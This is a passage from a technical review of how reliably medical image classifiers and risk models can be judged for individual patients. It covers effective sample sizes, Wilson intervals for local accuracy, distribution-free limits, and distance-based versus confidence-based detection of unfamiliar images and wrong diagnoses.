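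For these models, Thomassen and colleagues had to estimate Var(p̂) by simulation. They used a fitted model to generate new outcomes for the training patients, trained the same kind of model on them, and repeated this 200 times. They then used the variance of each patient's 200 predictions as the estimate of Var(p̂). In trials on 2,812 patients where they knew the right answer, this worked better than resampling the real patients, which made the random forest's values much too high. A hospital would receive all 200 models along with the main one. A large image network would need 200 rounds of training, and the five-network ensembles that researchers usually train are too small to estimate a variance well.

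The largest effective sample size (n_eff) for logistic regression, 63,125, is almost three times the number of training patients. If p is a patient's predicted risk and s is the standard error of its log-odds, n_eff is roughly 1/(s²p(1 − p)). With s = 0.5, n_eff is 25 at a risk of 20% but 404 at a risk of 1%. A patient far outside the training data can therefore have a very large n_eff if the model extrapolates to a risk near zero. Thomassen and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive, though it makes sense if the model is correct. A reliability map coloured by n_eff would use its strongest colours for some regions that should be left blank.

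### A precise risk from a wrong model

The formula holds only if the model is correct, and the model also determines which patients count as similar. In a smaller part of the GUSTO data, 28 of 1,214 patients were in shock when they reached hospital. A logistic regression with age and shock as predictors gave these 28 effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. With age alone, their effective sample sizes were far higher because the model grouped them with everyone else of their age. But shock greatly increases the risk of death, so the age-only model gave them a risk that was much too low, despite the reassuring effective sample sizes.

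In *Effective sample size* (2023), Thomassen and colleagues say it is debatable whether the measure can be compared between models. The random forest's median of 4 does not prove that logistic regression is better, because logistic regression gets much of its certainty from assuming a particular shape for the relation between the predictors and the risk.

Patients may have different views about who resembles them. Thomassen and colleagues suggest wording such as "effectively based on X people with similar age and comorbidities", and expect that a patient might ask, "but were any of them women?" Sex was not among the 15 predictors in their models.

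A large effective sample size also doesn't determine how often the model is right. Three in ten of the ambiguous spots are melanomas. A model might estimate this risk with a standard error of half a percentage point, which gives an effective sample size of 8,400, but its output of "mole" would still be wrong for 30% of these spots.

More training data reduces only some of the uncertainty. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compares 100 models of ovarian cancer risk that differ only in the random sample used to train them. For a new patient, 95% of the models' estimates fell within a range that averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000, although performance across the whole population hardly changed. *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026) summarises results from 59,400 models of the same disease.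 Uncertainty about the choice of model, and about whether the data and population suit the new patient, stayed large as the training samples grew. Steyerberg leaves open whether an effective sample size of ten would be a sensible minimum. At a risk of 20%, ten patients give a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points.

### Six test images in a cell

Local accuracy is also a proportion, so we can use the same binomial reasoning. We now count the labelled held-out cases near the patient, scoring each as 1 if the network was right and 0 if it was wrong.

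Take the 156 test images in a fifth of UTMap's breast ultrasound collection. If we lay a grid of 5 by 5 cells over the map and the images are spread evenly, each cell gets about six. Suppose the network is right on five of the six in one cell, an observed accuracy of 83%. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that behaves well in small samples, has the limits

[r + c²/(2k) ± c √(r(1 − r)/k + c²/(4k²))] / (1 + c²/k),

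where k is the number of cases, r is the share that the network got right and c is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With k = 6 and r = 5/6, it runs from 44% to 97%. The network may be worse than a coin toss for patients in this cell, or almost always right.

| Correct predictions | Observed accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 61% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
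| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The interval for nine correct out of ten is more than three times as wide as the one for 90 out of 100. Estimating an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 cases, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 35. The 156 test images would therefore support a map with four regions at a 10-point margin, or one region at a 5-point margin.

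A grid of small cells will also appear to show differences in accuracy where there are none. If the network's accuracy were 90% everywhere and each cell held six images, we would expect about 13 of the 25 cells to show 100%, nine to show 83% and three to show 67% or less. A doctor could easily conclude that the network is unreliable in those three cells.

### Showing that a region is safe

A hospital may be more interested in a minimum accuracy than in an estimate. Suppose it wants evidence, with one-sided confidence of 95%, that accuracy in some region is at least 95%. The simplest evidence is a run of held-out cases without an error. If the true accuracy were 95%, the chance of n correct predictions in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so the hospital needs at least 59 error-free cases. If there is one error, it needs at least 93 cases in total. Showing at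 least 99% accuracy with the same confidence takes 299 error-free cases.

Even if the model's true accuracy in a region is 99%, the region has a 45% chance of failing a test that requires 59 correct predictions in a row. A hospital that wanted to be fairly sure of approving good regions would have to collect more cases and allow a few errors.

Testing many cells at once makes false approvals likely. If 25 cells have 59 cases each and the true accuracy is just under 95% in every cell, each cell has nearly a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 71%. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of false approval among the cells, allowing 0.2% for each. Each cell then needs 122 error-free cases, or 3,050 over the whole map.

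These figures assume that the cases are independent, but images from the same patient usually aren't. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If a cell contains ten slices from each of six patients and ρ is 0.5, the 60 slices provide as much information as about 11 independent cases.

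Collecting enough cases is hardest where the map would be most useful, because held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training images and are rare in the same places. If 2% of patients fall in a region, a hospital needs about 2,950 labelled held-out cases to expect 59 from that region. It could instead seek out such patients, which would take far fewer labels, provided it can recognise them and they resemble the patients from that region who would normally arrive.

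### Replacing cells with neighbourhoods

A grid has the further drawback that two nearly identical images on either side of a line can get different accuracies. A kernel estimate avoids this by centring the neighbourhood on the new patient and giving nearer cases more weight:

â(z) = Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h) rᵢ / Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h).

Here zᵢ is the location of held-out case i, and rᵢ is 1 if the network was right about it and 0 otherwise. The function K falls with distance, and the width h determines how quickly. If three cases have weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the network was wrong only about the last, the estimate is 1.6/1.8, or 89%.

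For a large sample and a suitably small h, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(â(z)) ≈ C · a(z)(1 − a(z)) / (n hᵈ p_lab(z)),

where n is the number of held-out cases, d is the number of dimensions, p_lab(z) is the density of labelled held-out cases at z, and C depends on the shape of K. The volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to hᵈ, so n hᵈ p_lab(z) is roughly the number of held-out cases inside it. The formula is thus the binomial variance again, with a soft edge to the cell. Dividing a(z)(1 − a(z)) by this variance gives an effective sample size for accuracy.

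The density in this formula is that of the held-out labelled cases, not the training images. Adding 10,000 training images around z but no held-out ones may improve the network there, but the new estimate of its accuracy will be no more precise than before. In a region with hardly any training images, 200 held-out labelled cases are enough to show whether the network works.

A wide neighbourhood contains more cases, which reduces the variance, but it also mixes in patients for whom the accuracy is different. Suppose accuracy is 50% in a small pocket of the feature space and 95% around it. If a neighbourhood centred on the pocket draws a tenth of its weight from inside the pocket, the estimate will be about 90.5%. More held-out cases with the same h would only narrow the interval around 90.5%. The size of this bias depends on how fast accuracy changes with distance. If accuracy changes by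 at most two points per unit of distance, a neighbourhood with a radius of five units has a bias of at most ten points. To reduce the bias, the developer must shrink the neighbourhood, which leaves fewer cases.

### The cost of many dimensions

Halving h leaves about a quarter of the cases in two dimensions. In ten dimensions it leaves about one in 1,024.

The same problem appears if we fix the number of cases in a neighbourhood and look at how large it must be. Suppose the data are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional cube, and a smaller cube inside it must hold 10% of them. The smaller cube's edge must be 0.1^(1/d) of the full range, which is 32% in two dimensions, 79% in ten and 99.5% in 500. A neighbourhood that covers 79% of the range of every feature is not local in any useful sense, and the patients in it may have little in common.

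Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that the typical error of a nearest-neighbour estimate of a probability shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of dimensions in the feature space, if there is a limit to how fast the probability changes across that space. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2 + d) times as many cases, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in ten.

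A network may output 500 numbers per image, but many of them rise and fall together, so the images do not fill a cube. They may instead lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional although it occupies three-dimensional space. Barber notes that the faster rate for the surface's own dimension may then apply. A long feature vector is therefore not enough reason to dismiss local estimates.

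How much this helps depends on the surface's dimension. With ten dimensions, halving the error still takes 4,096 times as many cases, and with 20 it takes about four million times as many. A developer who relies on this argument should therefore measure the dimension for their own network. The surface also describes only the images the developer has already collected, so an X-ray with an unfamiliar fault may lie off it, with no held-out cases nearby.

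An accuracy estimate needs fewer patients on a two-dimensional map because it measures something different. The accuracy at a point on the map is an average over all the patients at that point. If two equally large groups with accuracies of 95% and 65% overlap on the map, the correct figure for their shared location is 80%, which is not the accuracy for either group. A doctor can still use that figure, as long as nobody presents it as the accuracy for images like a particular patient's.

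### Intervals without assumptions

Local estimates assume that accuracy changes gradually, which a developer may be unable to verify. An interval for a(z) that is valid for any pattern of errors would be better. Barber proves that such intervals exist but cannot be precise.

The theorem applies to any outcome that is 0 or 1, such as whether a fixed network is right about a new image. A procedure uses n independent cases from one distribution to produce an interval for the probability that the outcome is 1, given the next case's feature vector. For every possible distribution, the interval must contain the true probability at least, say, 95% of the time, averaged over samples and new cases. Because this is an average, the procedure may do badly for some feature vectors. Barber shows that for any distribution in which no single feature vector has a positive probability, the interval's average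 length has a lower limit that does not depend on n.

If the network's accuracy is 90% at every location, Barber's formula gives an average length of at least 75 percentage points for 95% intervals, however many held-out cases there are. If the accuracy is 99% everywhere, this minimum is 10 points. It falls to zero only if the outcome at each location is certain.

Suppose the network has a 90% chance of being right at every location. In a second scenario, it is always right at 90% of locations and always wrong at the other 10%, with the two kinds mixed too finely to form a pattern. No two held-out cases share a location, so the data look the same in both scenarios, with nine in ten answers right and the errors scattered at random. An interval from 88% to 92% would be correct everywhere in the first scenario and wrong everywhere in the second, where the true local accuracy is always 0% or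 100%. Because the guarantee covers both scenarios and they can't be told apart from the data, the intervals have to be wide in both.

The second world is hardly realistic, since a network would have to succeed and fail on practically identical images for no reason. Most people would rule it out by assumption, but the interval's validity then depends on that assumption. Features that fail to separate a collapsed lung from normal ones can produce a similar problem on a coarser scale. Conformal prediction, which outputs sets of possible diagnoses, has a related difficulty when its guarantee must hold at a single location.

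Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the case where locations can repeat, using the number of distinct feature values that account for most of the patients. They call this number the effective support size, M. If M is much larger than n² and the outcomes are noisy, the average length of a valid interval again cannot shrink towards zero. If M is much smaller than n², it can, and the best possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/√n.

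The square comes from counting pairs. Among 156 cases there are 12,090 pairs, and if a million locations are equally likely, the expected number of pairs that share one is about 0.01. Repeats distinguish the two worlds because two cases at the same location always have the same result in the world of fixed successes and failures, but sometimes differ in the other. The argument also holds for digital images, which are not truly continuous, because the number of possible images is finite but so large that exact repeats practically never occur.

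Lee and Barber add that knowing the feature distribution exactly would not lower their limit. Even if a hospital worked out the density everywhere from millions of unlabelled X-rays, it could not estimate the model's accuracy at any one point in feature space more precisely without further assumptions.

Their upper bound is mainly of theoretical interest. They construct an interval that is valid for any distribution and reaches the best rate if the patients are spread fairly evenly over M locations and the developer starts with a good guess at the probabilities. But its constants are so large that, with 25 locations and a million cases, the formula still gives 95% intervals from 0% to 100%. They leave a practical version to future work.

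Binomial intervals still work for map cells if the makers fix the cells before looking at the test results. Each interval is then for the cell's average accuracy, which exists however irregular the accuracy is inside the cell. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the general version, in which valid intervals can shrink to zero width as n grows if the features have only finitely many possible values, as the cell number does. Barber calls the average gap between the probability at a point and the average for its cell the "blur" of the partition. A cell's interval doesn't include the blur, so the map's legend should label the figure as an average for the cell.

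### A method that accepts the assumptions

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, assume that probabilities vary smoothly and build a practical score on kernel estimates. Their method, NUQ, takes the features of the training images from a finished network, so nobody has to retrain it. For two classes, it estimates η, the share of class 1 among nearby training images, and then computes

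U = min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) · τ,

where τ is the standard error of the kernel estimate. The first term measures noise and the second a shortage of examples. With η = 0.3 and τ = 0.05, the score is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. This separates an ambiguous spot in a dense region from an easy one in a sparse region, which a density score alone cannot do.

Kotelevskii and colleagues prove that a rule that uses this score to either predict or abstain approaches the lowest possible loss as the training set grows. The proof requires regularity conditions on the distributions and a positive density at the location. The width h must also shrink to zero, slowly enough for the number of cases in the neighbourhood to keep growing. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many images are enough. The theorem is also about the kernel classifier, whose predictions may differ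 from the network's. On a collection of everyday pictures in 100 classes, their predictions matched 97.5% of the time.

Another assumption is that an image at a given location in feature space has the same chance of each diagnosis in training and in use. This could be false at a hospital where melanoma is twice as common as in the training data, even if the photographs are no different.

The formula for τ has weaknesses in small samples. It accounts for the variance of the estimate but not the bias from a wide neighbourhood. It also multiplies by η(1 − η), so the estimated standard error is zero whenever all the neighbours used belong to one class, however few or distant they are. The Wilson interval is more cautious, ranging from 61% to 100% for six correct predictions out of six.

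The image experiments tested how well NUQ recognises unfamiliar pictures (OOD detection). With the 100-class collection as the familiar data, its AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers was 89.7%, compared with 79.7% for softmax confidence and 89.6% for DDU, a method based on feature density. The experiments on abstaining from doubtful predictions used short texts, where NUQ matched or beat softmax confidence and helped most when there was very little training data. None of the experiments used medical images.

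NUQ also estimates η from the network's own training images, so memorised labels can push the estimate too close to 0 or 1. To map reliability, a developer could apply the same kernel estimate to held-out cases, replacing each label with whether the model's prediction was right. With only 156 test images, the neighbourhoods would have to be very wide.

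## Rulers on skin photographs: unusual images and wrong diagnoses

Labelled held-out cases are expensive, so developers often replace measured accuracy with distance from the training data, which they can compute for any image without knowing the diagnosis. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested this substitute in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and ultrasound scans without annotations, then gave them images with rulers or annotations. Distance was much better than softmax confidence at detecting the unusual images, but worse at detecting wrong diagnoses.

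### Two versions of 478 images

Anthony and Kamnitsas hand-sorted a public collection of skin photographs into 1,403 without a ruler and 250 with one, for a network that told ordinary moles from other lesions. They also hand-sorted a collection of breast ultrasound images into 552 clean images and 228 with annotations, for a network that distinguished normal, benign and malignant cases. These appear to be the same 780 images that UTMap's developers used, in which case about three in ten of UTMap's ultrasound images had annotations.

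Rulers and annotations are artefacts that carry no information about the disease, so they don't change the correct diagnosis. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained two standard network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG16, on 90% of the clean images. They used the remaining 10%, about 140 skin and 55 ultrasound images, as familiar test cases. They trained each design five times and averaged the results.

They also made a second version of each of the 478 images that contained artefacts. They marked the artefact's pixels, covered them with a patch from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. A generative model might have produced a more natural picture but could also have introduced a new artefact or changed the lesion.

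The researchers compared two versions of each image, with and without the ruler, to see how the ruler affected the diagnosis. A network could be right on both versions, wrong on both, right only without the ruler, or right only with it. A prediction that is right only with the ruler counts as a success in ordinary accuracy, even though the network would have been wrong without the ruler.

### Computing the distance

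A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears at each position. Anthony and Kamnitsas averaged each channel over its J × J positions:

z_m = (1/J²) Σᵢ Σⱼ h_ijm,

where h_ijm is the value of channel m at position (i, j). The averages form the feature vector z. For each diagnosis, they computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training images' vectors. An image's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ, to the nearest diagnosis.

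The covariance matrix accounts for features that rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are one unit above the mean, the squared distance is about 1.05. If one is a unit above and the other a unit below, it is 20, because training images rarely show that combination.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes a lot of data. With 64 channels, the matrix has 2,080 separate entries, and there were only about 113 normal ultrasound images to estimate them from.

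### Unusual images and wrong answers

For ResNet-18, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Images | Score | OOD detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, with rulers as the artefact | Softmax confidence | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Skin, with rulers as the artefact | Mahalanobis distance | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Ultrasound, with annotations as the artefact | Softmax confidence | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Ultrasound, with annotations as the artefact | Mahalanobis distance | 77.1% | 52.7% |

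Softmax confidence was no better than guessing at identifying which skin photographs had a ruler. Distance did much better, but it was barely better than guessing at identifying wrong diagnoses on ultrasound.

The failure detection result for skin is less clear. There were at most about 390 test photographs. If a quarter of the diagnoses were wrong, each AUROC would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so a difference of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. The 13.6-point difference on ultrasound is harder to attribute to chance. With VGG16, distance also scored lower than confidence, at 57.8% against 62.0% on skin and 52.2% against 62.4% on ultrasound.

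Anthony and Kamnitsas tested 16 scores. A version of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers was better at detecting rulers, raising ResNet-18's OOD detection on skin to 80.7%, but its failure detection was 61.7%, slightly below that of the simpler version. The highest failure detection of any score was 70.9%, from a modified confidence score with settings tuned on the unusual images, so none of the scores reliably detected wrong diagnoses.

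### How a ruler can raise confidence

A network can stay confident on an unfamiliar image, because an artefact can resemble a pattern that the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis. Developers who use low confidence to detect unfamiliar images will miss these cases. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose a lesion alone produces a gap of 1 in favour of "mole", which gives a confidence of 73%. If a ruler's edges add 2 in the same direction, confidence rises to 95%. If they add 2 in the opposite direction, the network changes its diagnosis and is still 73% confident. Confidence falls only if the artefact roughly cancels the evidence from the lesion.

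Anthony and Kamnitsas show skin photographs in which a ruler led the model to make confident predictions, some right and some wrong. They also cite a theoretical result that networks of this kind can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger case from surgical video, with a network that identified instruments in gallbladder operations. When the network labelled an instrument a grasper, its mean confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, where the instruments were different. The kidney surgery frames also clustered near the grasper class in feature space, so a distance measured there could fail to flag them as unfamiliar.

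### How filtering by distance can lower accuracy

Anthony and Kamnitsas then used each score to filter VGG16's predictions, discarding those that scored below a threshold set on the clean test images. The confidence filter raised accuracy but hardly changed the proportion of images with artefacts. Among the artefact images it kept, a larger share were classified correctly only because of the artefact. This can inflate the AUROC for failure detection, which counts those predictions as correct. The distance filter removed more of the artefact images, but the predictions it kept were sometimes less accurate than the full set, even for clean images.

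A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature separates two equally common diagnoses, with a mean of −1 for moles, a mean of 1 for melanomas, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best possible classifier predicts melanoma above 0 and mole below it. A lesion at 0 is one standard deviation from each mean and is equally likely to be either. A lesion at 3 is two standard deviations from the nearer mean, but it has a 99.8% chance of being a melanoma. A filter that accepts distances up to 1.5 would therefore keep the lesion at 0 and discard the one at 3. Training density is no better a guide here, because it is about nine times as high at 0 as at 3.

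The lesion at 3 is easy because of the difference between its distances to the two diagnoses. The smallest distance alone does not measure this difference, but the trust score and UTMap's NRS use both distances.

### Using both scores

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend filtering predictions by distance first, then by confidence. In their test, the remaining predictions were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on artefacts.

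Combining the filters means doctors have to read more images themselves. If each filter accepts 75% of familiar images and the two are independent, only about 56% pass both. The comparison used fixed thresholds, so the filters accepted different numbers of predictions. A stricter confidence filter that rejected as many images as the combination might have raised accuracy just as much, though it would probably have accepted more images with rulers.

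On everyday photographs, Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit from combining scores. They added a rescaled Mahalanobis score to a rescaled softmax confidence. For some networks, the sum detected unfamiliar textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on other unfamiliar classes. They tested only OOD detection, so their result does not contradict the gain in accuracy, but it suggests that hospitals should test a combination on their own images before relying on it.

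### What the 2022 benchmarks had found

Two benchmarks from 2022 had already given reasons to doubt distance as a guide to errors. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores, mostly on images from the same sources as the training data, and found that none consistently beat softmax confidence. The trust score did well on some collections but fell clearly behind on microscope images of kidney cells and on chest X-rays for pneumonia. In t-SNE plots of the feature space, the classes overlapped in these two collections, and a score based on neighbours gives little information when the neighbours have mixed diagnoses.

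The main comparison led to the same conclusion with two other network designs. Softmax confidence had an AUROC above 75% on every collection, but even at a false alarm rate of 20%, it missed many errors on most collections.

Jaeger and colleagues covered more kinds of shift and used a different measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They ranked predictions by a score, accepted only those above a threshold and computed the error rate among them. The AURC is the average of this error rate over all thresholds, so lower is better. A low AURC requires both an accurate classifier and a score that ranks wrong predictions below correct ones.

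They computed Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer, a newer network design, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. On familiar tissue slides, the AURC was 0.12% for distance and 0.009% for softmax confidence. On slides from subgroups absent from training, it was 9.5% for distance and 6.3% for softmax confidence. Distance also did worse than softmax confidence on digitally corrupted photographs.

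Distance did better than confidence on some images from entirely new classes. When Jaeger and colleagues left some digits out of training on photographs of house numbers, distance had an AURC of 12.4%, against 14.7% for confidence (lower is better). But distance did worse when they left some animals out of training on wildlife photographs, at 36.0% against 26.7%.

A network trained only on moles and melanomas will misdiagnose every image of a third disease, and all of those images are unfamiliar. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues also removed the network's errors on familiar images, which left only errors on the new classes. Detecting failures then became almost the same task as detecting unfamiliar images. A ruler, by contrast, doesn't change the set of possible diagnoses, and the network can often still get the right one.

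### Detecting unfamiliar images in 2025

OpenMIBOOD is the largest test so far of OOD detection on medical images, with 24 methods and 14 datasets. It covers microscope images of tumour tissue, images of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The unfamiliar images include other types of cancer, other surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

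On these closely related but unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 78.6% for Mahalanobis distance in the network's last feature layer and 53.2% for softmax confidence. The four best methods all used features. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, output-based methods did better than feature-based ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may leave the feature space less fragmented.

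These results agree with the OOD column of the ruler experiment and justify using distance to detect, for example, that a hospital has changed its scanner. But OpenMIBOOD did not test whether the methods find wrong diagnoses, so a hospital cannot use the paper's ranking to choose a score for that purpose.

Li and colleagues, who ran the small experiment with cats and dogs, also measured how well larger networks' features separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a separate classifier on features from both groups, labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with features from the largest network, which was pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC on the harder images was more than five points below perfect. No score computed from the same features could reliably recover the missing information.

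Distance also gives weight to irrelevant features. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds. Tuning a distance score to find rulers could therefore make it less likely to detect an unfamiliar disease.

A more accurate estimate of training density doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues consider familiar data with a mean of 0 and unfamiliar data with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking points by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. With a wrong model whose mean is far below 0, larger values always count as more unusual, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. The true model does worse because it also ranks familiar points far below 0 as unusual, although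 the unfamiliar data lie mostly above 0.

Li and colleagues add that users may not want every unfamiliar image flagged. If scans from another hospital look slightly different, a network that still diagnoses them correctly is more useful than one that rejects them. Training a network to be uncertain about a large collection of outliers improved most detection results but lowered accuracy on mildly altered photographs by more than ten percentage points.

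### Evidence in favour of density

Two other studies report more encouraging results. In *An uncertainty estimator method based on the application of feature density*, Fuentes-Fino, Calderón-Ramírez and colleagues (2023) studied networks that classified mammograms as positive or negative for cancer. They made a histogram of each feature's values in the training images and used the histograms to judge how typical a new mammogram was. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this method does not assume that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution. But separate histograms cannot show which combinations of values are rare.

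They then compared the scores of correct and wrong predictions by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they don't overlap:

JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)).

Here P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. Feature density gave higher values than Mahalanobis distance with all three network designs, which suggests that it separates right from wrong predictions better. The difference was statistically significant with AlexNet, the oldest of the three, but not with DenseNet or MobileNet.

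The Jensen-Shannon distance would also be just as large if the wrong predictions were in the dense regions, so a high value does not establish that low density means error. Small samples inflate the distance too. Each test batch had 60 mammograms, and if ten predictions in a batch were wrong, a ten-bin histogram of their scores would almost certainly have empty bins by chance. Fuentes-Fino and colleagues did not compare either score with softmax confidence.

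Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, measured accuracy directly. Their method, Embedding Density, accepts a prediction only if a chosen number of training images lie within a chosen distance of the new image in the feature space of a network other than the classifier. They tested it on everyday photographs and used labelled images to choose the number and the distance.

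One of their classifiers was right on 69.6% of the photographs in a newer test set with the same classes as its training data. Their figures imply that accuracy averaged about 83% as they varied the share of predictions that the filter accepted between 10% and 100%. On ObjectNet, a much harder collection, the same classifier was right only 26.9% of the time, and the filter raised the average to about 43%, with large differences between subsets of the images. These averages depended heavily on the second network. The ones above are for DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million images. With the much smaller MobileNet-V2, they were only about 76% and 30%.

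This is evidence that predictions tend to be more accurate where training images are dense. The same kind of score had an AUROC of only 58.7% for OOD detection on the newer test set, so it can help find errors even when it barely separates the two collections.

### Shifts, baselines and tuning

The type and size of the shift explain some of the disagreement. Distance predicts errors better when the network misdiagnoses most unfamiliar images than when it still diagnoses them correctly, as it often can when a photograph includes a ruler. Some researchers also use distance to flag possible errors in segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or lesion.

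The number of classes may matter too. Kazanskii and Kasianov's classifiers chose among a thousand everyday categories, and some of these categories must have looked quite different from most of the training examples. The ruler experiment had two or three diagnoses, and many errors probably came from ambiguous lesions in the middle of the data. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

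Studies also differ in what they compare density with. Kazanskii and Kasianov's main results show that filtering by density is better than no filtering, which would be true of most reasonable confidence scores. They don't show that it is better than filtering by softmax confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas compared distance with softmax confidence and found that distance did worse.

Rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both 0.99999999 and 0.999999999 to 1, so the baseline can no longer rank those two predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the failure detection AUROC of one vision transformer from 94.9% to 85.9%, so a rival score could appear nine points better just because of rounding.

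Tuning also makes methods hard to compare. The best method in OpenMIBOOD had an average AUROC of 96.1%, but the method's developers set its weights using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and a hospital doesn't know in advance what its unfamiliar images will look like.

### Density depends on coordinates and layers

Even a perfectly known density has no fixed meaning as a measure of how unusual an image is, because it depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base their argument on the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function f moves each point x to f(x), the density becomes

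p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|,

where the determinant of J(x), the matrix of f's derivatives, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Suppose 80% of training images have feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20% have values spread evenly between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.8 and 0.2. If we stretch the first interval to eight times its length and keep the second the same length, the densities become 0.1 and 0.2. The second group is now in the denser region, although the images are the same and a classifier could undo the stretch and make exactly the same predictions.

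Local accuracy stays the same after the stretch because the same patients still share each location, and the same proportion of them are diagnosed correctly. A rule that converts density into accuracy can therefore work in one set of coordinates and fail in another. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable function can give the points almost any ranking by density. It can also make the density equal everywhere by replacing each value with its percentile. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which anomalies have higher values on average than ordinary data. After the change to percentiles, the anomalies cluster near the top of the scale, but low density cannot identify them because the ordinary data have the same density everywhere.

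Rotating the features or multiplying them by constants doesn't change Mahalanobis distances, because the covariance matrix changes to match. Nonlinear transformations can change them. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that two images with values of −2 and 2 are equally far from the mean. If the network output the exponential of that feature instead, the same images would be about 0.7 and 2.7 standard deviations from the new mean.

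Training shapes the coordinates of a network's feature space, so density in that space may still be related to accuracy. Le Lan and Dinh ask researchers to state the assumptions that would make density informative, and developers can check these assumptions against labelled cases.

Later layers discard information and mostly keep what helps with the diagnosis, so moving to another layer changes more than the coordinates. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which is why Anthony and Kamnitsas measured distance there to find rulers. In OpenMIBOOD's tissue slides, Mahalanobis distance in the last feature layer detected a change of scanner with an AUROC of 58.6%. The benchmark's best method, which combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, reached 99.2%, though tuning its weights probably helped too. It did much worse on another type of tumour from the same scanner and institution,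 and Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success comes from detecting changes in how the images were made.

Anthony and Kamnitsas say that distance was a poor guide to errors whichever layer they used, but they do not publish the figures for each layer. A developer who wants to try other layers would have to compare them on labelled held-out cases, which are expensive and which distance was supposed to replace.

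## Failed segmentations: Covid-19 lung scans and liver CT

In segmentation, a network decides for each voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of a scan whether it belongs to the organ or lesion. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), González, Gotkowski and colleagues used distance from the training data to warn of failures in a network that outlines Covid-19 damage in chest CT scans. Their method recognised scans from other hospitals much better than rival methods. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (2026), Bennett, Woodland and colleagues tested warnings on the actual failures of a liver network already in clinical use. The best warning in their test measured how much five networks disagreed about the outline, not distance from the training data.

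An outline can be partly right, so researchers usually grade it with the Dice score:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the set of voxels that the network marked and B is the set that an expert marked. If the network marks 80 voxels, the expert marks 120 and they share 60, the score is 120/200 = 0.6. A perfect match scores 1. González and colleagues treat outlines below 0.6 as low quality.

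### How a scan gets its distance

They trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation framework, on 160 Covid-19 scans from several countries and kept 39 for testing. The network processes each scan in overlapping patches. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each patch into features, and its second half turns those features into an outline.

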